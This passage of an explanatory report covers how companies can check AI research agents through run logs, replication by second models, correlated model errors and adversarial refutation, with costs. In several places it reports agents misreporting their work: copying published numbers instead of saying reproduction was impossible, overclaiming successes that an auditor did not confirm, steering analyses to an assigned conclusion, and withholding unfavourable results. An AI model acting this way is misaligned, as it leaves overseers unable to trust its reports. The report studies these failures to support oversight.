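In Yin and colleagues' design, a log entry can hold a reference to a file and the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so the log doesn't have to contain sensitive files. Someone who later gets access to the file can recalculate the hash, which will differ if the file has changed. The number of runs and tests reveals few secrets on its own, so a company could publish it along with the total computing time. The company could share the entries with selected reviewers and let an outside auditor open the files.

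The company also has to keep the records long enough for someone to use them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing AI researchers' full reasoning traces, intermediate data and code at least temporarily, so that later analysis can reveal incompetent or fraudulent work. A sensible minimum would be to keep them until another team has had time to replicate the result.

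Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every manuscript from an AI research system. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that covers the number of attempts and the rule for selecting results. They define an execution trace as the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or a selected transcript isn't enough. By their count, 67% of 24 research systems already disclosed how they selected results. That figure is rough, because a second person who classified a sample of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on this point only 60% of the time.

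Yin and colleagues think that full adoption of their own design may be unrealistic in the short term, so they ask venues and tool builders for five things:

- a permanent identifier for every claim, table, figure, experiment log and code version
- a record of what each of these came from
- scores attached to the particular item they judge, not to the run as a whole
- a link from each claim to its evidence, if possible to the exact value
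- entries for human interventions, rejected candidates and changes of plan

A company can enforce such rules more easily than a journal. It owns or rents the computers, so it can create the log automatically and reject any report without one. A journal has only the log the company sends and can't tell whether it covers all the runs. To check, the journal would need a separate record of the computing time, such as a statement from the cloud provider, and would still have to trust the company about which projects used the time.

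## Replication by separate models

A run log shows what the AI researcher did, but not whether someone else doing the same work would get the same result. The manager can check this by having a second model repeat some of the work.

### Four ways to repeat a study

People use the word "replication" for several different tasks. In the filter study, a second model could do any of the following:

- Rerun the code. The second model runs the AI researcher's own scripts on the same saved answers and checks that the same numbers come out.
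- Rebuild the analysis. It gets the data and the report's description of the method, and writes new code without seeing the old.
- Test the claim on new data. It trains new models with new seeds and scores them on new problems.
- Investigate the question blind. It gets only the original question, such as whether removing duplicate documents helps with word problems, and never sees the report.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, follows a common convention of calling work on new data "replication" and work on the same data "reproduction". The table shows which problems each task is likely to catch.

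| Problem | Rerun the code | Rebuild the analysis | Test on new data | Investigate blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | Rarely | Often | Often, with new code | Often |
| Lucky runs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible analysis | No | Only choices the report leaves out | Mostly | Yes |
| Framing | No | Rarely | Only if the test covers the whole claim | Often |
| Unreported contrary results | No | No | No | Sometimes |

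Rerunning the code catches the least, because a bug gives the same wrong answer twice, but it takes only minutes and exposes reported numbers that no code produced. Rebuilding the analysis can expose the bug but not a lucky seed, since the second model is still analysing the same 40 trained models. New data remove the advantage of an analysis that happened to suit the old scores, but not a bias in the method itself, such as an unfair marking rule. If the report claims better "mathematical reasoning", a new set of arithmetic word problems also can't show that the claim is too broad.

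### What a successful replication is worth

In the earlier example, where the AI researcher tested each hypothesis ten times, one further test on fresh data raised the share of reported successes that are real from 22% to 82%. A replication by a second model would have the same effect if it had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate.

Before the replication, the odds that a reported success is real are 100 to 361. Passing the replication multiplies those odds by 80/5, or 16, raising them to 1,600 to 361.

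The 5% figure assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the AI researcher's mistakes. Suppose the filter removes documents that write whole numbers with a decimal point. Models trained on the filtered data then answer "12" where the others answer "12.0", and a script that accepts only exact matches with the answer key scores this as better arithmetic. A second model that writes the same kind of script will find the same gain with new seeds and new problems. If flaws like this let 40% of false results pass, a successful replication only doubles the odds that a result is real, and the share of real results rises from 22% to about 36%.

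| Second model | Chance of confirming a real effect | Chance of confirming a false one | Share real if it confirms | Share real if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and competent | 80% | 5% | 82% | 6% |
| Shares a flaw | 80% | 40% | 36% | 8% |
| Independent but often fails at the task | 41% | 5% | 69% | 15% |

Asking the flawed model to repeat its test doesn't help. Suppose the flaw makes the same false results pass every time, and other false results pass 5% of the time. Only 32% of the results that pass twice are real, a smaller share than among those that pass once, because real effects can fail each test by chance while the false results caused by the flaw always pass.

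If a result came from a lucky seed, even a copy of the AI researcher would expose it by rerunning the experiment with new seeds. A different model is useful mainly for catching errors in design, coding and interpretation.

### Can agents do the work?

Agents are already good at rerunning code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on rerunning published analyses, using a benchmark called SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. The team kept only results that came out the same three times when people ran the code, so the figures measure the agents' performance rather than the quality of social science.

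Ten of the tasks lacked essential data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents recognised this every time. But when the team also gave them the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the work was impossible.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a confirmatory prompt, much like the one in the immigration study, which told the agents to select the results closest to the published ones. On the impossible tasks, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Each percentage comes from 30 attempts, so Claude Code's 70% is not meaningfully higher than its earlier 63%. Seeing the paper had already raised Claude Code's score, while Codex seems to have reacted more to the prompt. Codex's score on the whole benchmark also rose, from 62% to 74%,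 partly because it gave up less often. A company that only counted matches would have concluded that the confirmatory prompt made Codex a better checker.

A second model should get the data and the method but not the reported numbers. Kohler and colleagues built their system this way after agents in early versions often copied the results they could see. One model extracts the method from a paper and blanks out every number in the results tables. An agent that never sees the paper or its code then writes new code to fill in the blanks.

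They tried this on 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. The sign result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. It also leaves out the estimates that the agents failed to produce, about 18% on average.

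Results also varied when the same agent tried again. On 20 of the papers, more than 80% of tables got nearly the same grade across three attempts, but about half of the individual estimates differed significantly between attempts. One mismatched number is therefore weak evidence against a report.

Machine learning papers are closer to the filter study, and agents do much worse on them. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from a leading conference and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when agents had to train the models themselves and 15% when they had to write the code. The test included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

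With a success rate of 41%, a failed replication is weak evidence against the report. In the table above, it lowers the share of real results only from 22% to 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues also found 76 attempts in which an agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the published number. Nobody had repeated these experiments by hand, so the team couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistake by the agent or differences in seeds and hardware.

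The second model's verdict needs checking too. The agents in *RECLAIM* claimed 128 successes, while a separate AI auditor that read their logs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark that also covers other sciences. It tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks in 12 research areas. The best one earned 59% of the available credit but completed only 14% of the tasks in full. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they did worst at validating their results, which is the skill a replicator most needs. Training may help. *RECLAIM* can be rebuilt each year from new papers, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) offers 310 tasks in which an agent has to recreate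 a figure without seeing the original plot.

### How independent is another model?

Replicating a result with another company's model appears to help avoid shared flaws, but less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have given 33%. After adjustment for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was nearly seven points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

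Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. But a second model is meant to catch tempting mistakes, whatever their cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. They start from an existing formula:

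similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the team compared only models from different developers.

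They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Meta model. An AI reviewer may therefore be too lenient with a report from a similar model.

Both studies used older models and multiple-choice questions, and results from other tasks are mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of small models that estimated unknown quantities. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), switching models made a large difference. When GPT-6.1 answered questions about images a second time, comparing its two answers exposed 4 of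 its 23 errors, while comparing its answers with another model's exposed 14.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewing, which is closer to checking a report. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code and writing, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (57%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (43%).

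GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, which would weaken this apparently strong support for using a different model. It found as many errors alone as Opus did in two attempts, and the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Opus. Opus did best on code, and the models from other companies did best on documents. Together, Opus and GPT-5.4 found 57% of the errors. They would have found about 64% if they had missed errors independently, so they tended to miss some of the same ones. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

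None of these studies measured how often a second model confirms a false research finding, so the 40% in the calculation is only an illustration. A company could measure the rate. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each AI judge on cases with known answers, separately for each model it judges. For the filters, the company could write 100 reports that claim a benefit from deleting documents at random, build typical mistakes into some of them, and count how many the second model confirms. If it confirmed 40, the manager would know that its approval is weak evidence.

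### One idea, many programs

Even an honest and competent second model may get a different result because it writes a different program. For example, the instruction "remove duplicate documents" leaves open how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates and which copy to keep.

In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much implementation choices affect results. They had agents write 3,048 programs for 31 tasks in which a model sorts rows of data into categories. Several agents received the same written idea and implemented it separately. In the main follow-up experiment, the accuracy of programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In a typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two correct answers.

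The team also simulated an AI researcher promoting its best result. They took the idea with the best average over five programs, kept its highest-scoring program, and tested that program on data they had not used for the selection. It beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points in one setup and 0.80 in the other. New programs for the same idea beat the baseline by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. More than half of the gain in each setup therefore came from the chosen program rather than the idea.

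These averages need some caution because they include penalties for programs that crashed or strayed from the idea, and a few tasks produced most of the difference. When Ning and colleagues counted only faithful programs, the chosen program's advantage in one setup fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 after they removed one task. They found no significant differences in their four primary tests, which compared ways of choosing between ideas.

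The manager's plans determine what the second model should repeat. If the company will use the AI researcher's own filter program, the second model should test that program on new runs. If engineers will write a new filter for the next large model, the second model should also write a new one.

*The Implementation Lottery* also gives a standard formula for dividing the budget between new programs and new seeds. The best number of seeds per program is

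(standard deviation between seeds / standard deviation between programs) × √(cost of a program / cost of a run).

When results vary by 1.3 points between seeds and 1 point between programs, and a program costs $40 to write and $10 per run, the best number of runs per program is 2.6. To learn whether the idea works, the company would do better to train its 30 filtered models with about ten versions of the filter, three runs each, than with one version.

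### Results that nobody offers for replication

Suppose the AI researcher also found that the filtered models answered history questions worse, and left this out of the report. A second model trains 60 new models, writes 1,000 new word problems and confirms the gain in arithmetic. The replication is sound and independent, but the manager still doesn't know that the filtered models are worse at history questions.

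The main limit of replication as a safeguard is that it can raise the manager's confidence in a chosen result from 22% to 82% without revealing anything about the results the AI researcher withheld. It may even make matters worse, because a manager who sees the word "replicated" has less reason to ask what else the AI researcher found.

The AI researcher should at least not choose which claims the second model tests. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, six of them false. If the AI researcher nominates five for replication, it can pick them from the 14 it is surest of. If someone instead draws five at random after the report is submitted, there is an 87% chance that at least one is false. The manager could add the claims that matter most for the decision, since a random draw may miss them.

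A draw from the report still can't include the history questions, so the company also has to draw from the run log, or the manager has to list questions that a good report should have answered. For a filter that changes all of the training data, for example, an obvious question is whether anything got worse.

A blind investigation is another way to find what the report left out. Suppose the AI researcher tried nine filters and reported the only one that worked. A second model that knows only the question, and happens to try three of the same nine, will find at least two that fail. The manager will then learn that most filters of this kind don't work, without seeing the AI researcher's records. But the second model has only a one in three chance of trying the filter that worked, so if it finds no useful filter, that doesn't refute the report. Agents are also unreliable at such open-ended work,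 as shown by the two rejected manuscripts that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

### Rewarding contrary evidence

The company can ask a second model to try to refute a claim rather than confirm it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that every claim from an AI-assisted analysis should come with evidence of serious attempts to refute it. The agent that did the analysis would also act as its critic, looking for other explanations and running the checks most likely to overturn the result. Journals would require data and code that a reviewer can run, and would encourage reviewers to use their own agents to attack the main claim. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but an agent that can produce analyses with very little time and effort can produce attempted refutations just as easily.

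A company could also reward a separate model for finding contrary evidence. The two models would then have opposed interests, which is what makes rival experts useful. The second model might test the filter on history questions, with larger models and under other marking rules. Any of these results could change the manager's decision, even if the original claim is true.

However, a model with this incentive can also report selectively. Fa and Culjak show how easily a goal can shape an analysis. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded. The first agent found that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every 10 extra units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found a rise of 0.005 points, which was far from significant.

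The two agents' estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present the conclusions as conflicting. The second agent's interval ran from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second result was less precise, but it was not evidence against the link. A model rewarded for contrary evidence could cast doubt on a sound report in the same way, by running a test too small to detect the effect and calling the result a failed replication. It could also run 20 tests for harmful side effects and report only the one that raised a false alarm.

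The critic therefore has to work under the same rules as the AI researcher, with a plan, a log and a test precise enough to matter. It should also be rewarded only after someone has confirmed the contrary evidence. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from the machine learning conference ICML took this precaution by verifying every claimed refutation again.

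POPPER, an existing system that Fa and Culjak cite as proof that the approach is feasible, limits false alarms mathematically. It tries to refute a hypothesis in a series of tests and converts each p-value into an e-value, which can be multiplied across tests. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs, as long as it includes them all. POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in a fraction of the time. But it only analyses existing databases, so it can't fix flaws in the data collection.

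### What it costs

In the configurations for which Kohler and colleagues report costs, rebuilding an analysis cost $0.93 to $7.54 per paper, and the average run took 8 to 35 minutes. A company could afford this for every report. Attempts in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing, but most failed, so the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66.

New training runs cost more. In the filter study, 60 new models at 5 GPU hours each would take 300 hours, about 14% of the 2,160 hours that the AI researcher's own search took. At the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, the new runs would cost $600. A blind investigation as thorough as the original would cost roughly another $4,300, which a company might spend on a decision about its next large model but not on every report.

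Disagreements also take up people's time. If a second model tested all 461 reported successes in the earlier example, about 363 would fail. Somebody would have to decide which failures to re-examine, and would also have to check the second model's explanation of each one, since that explanation is another report.

Some results are too expensive to replicate at the scale that matters. If one training run of the next large model costs millions of dollars, nobody will pay for 60 runs to test a filter. The second model can instead repeat the experiment on models of several smaller sizes and check whether the gain shrinks as size increases. If the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.3 over three sizes, the manager has a good reason not to count on it in the large model, even though each smaller experiment confirmed the report.
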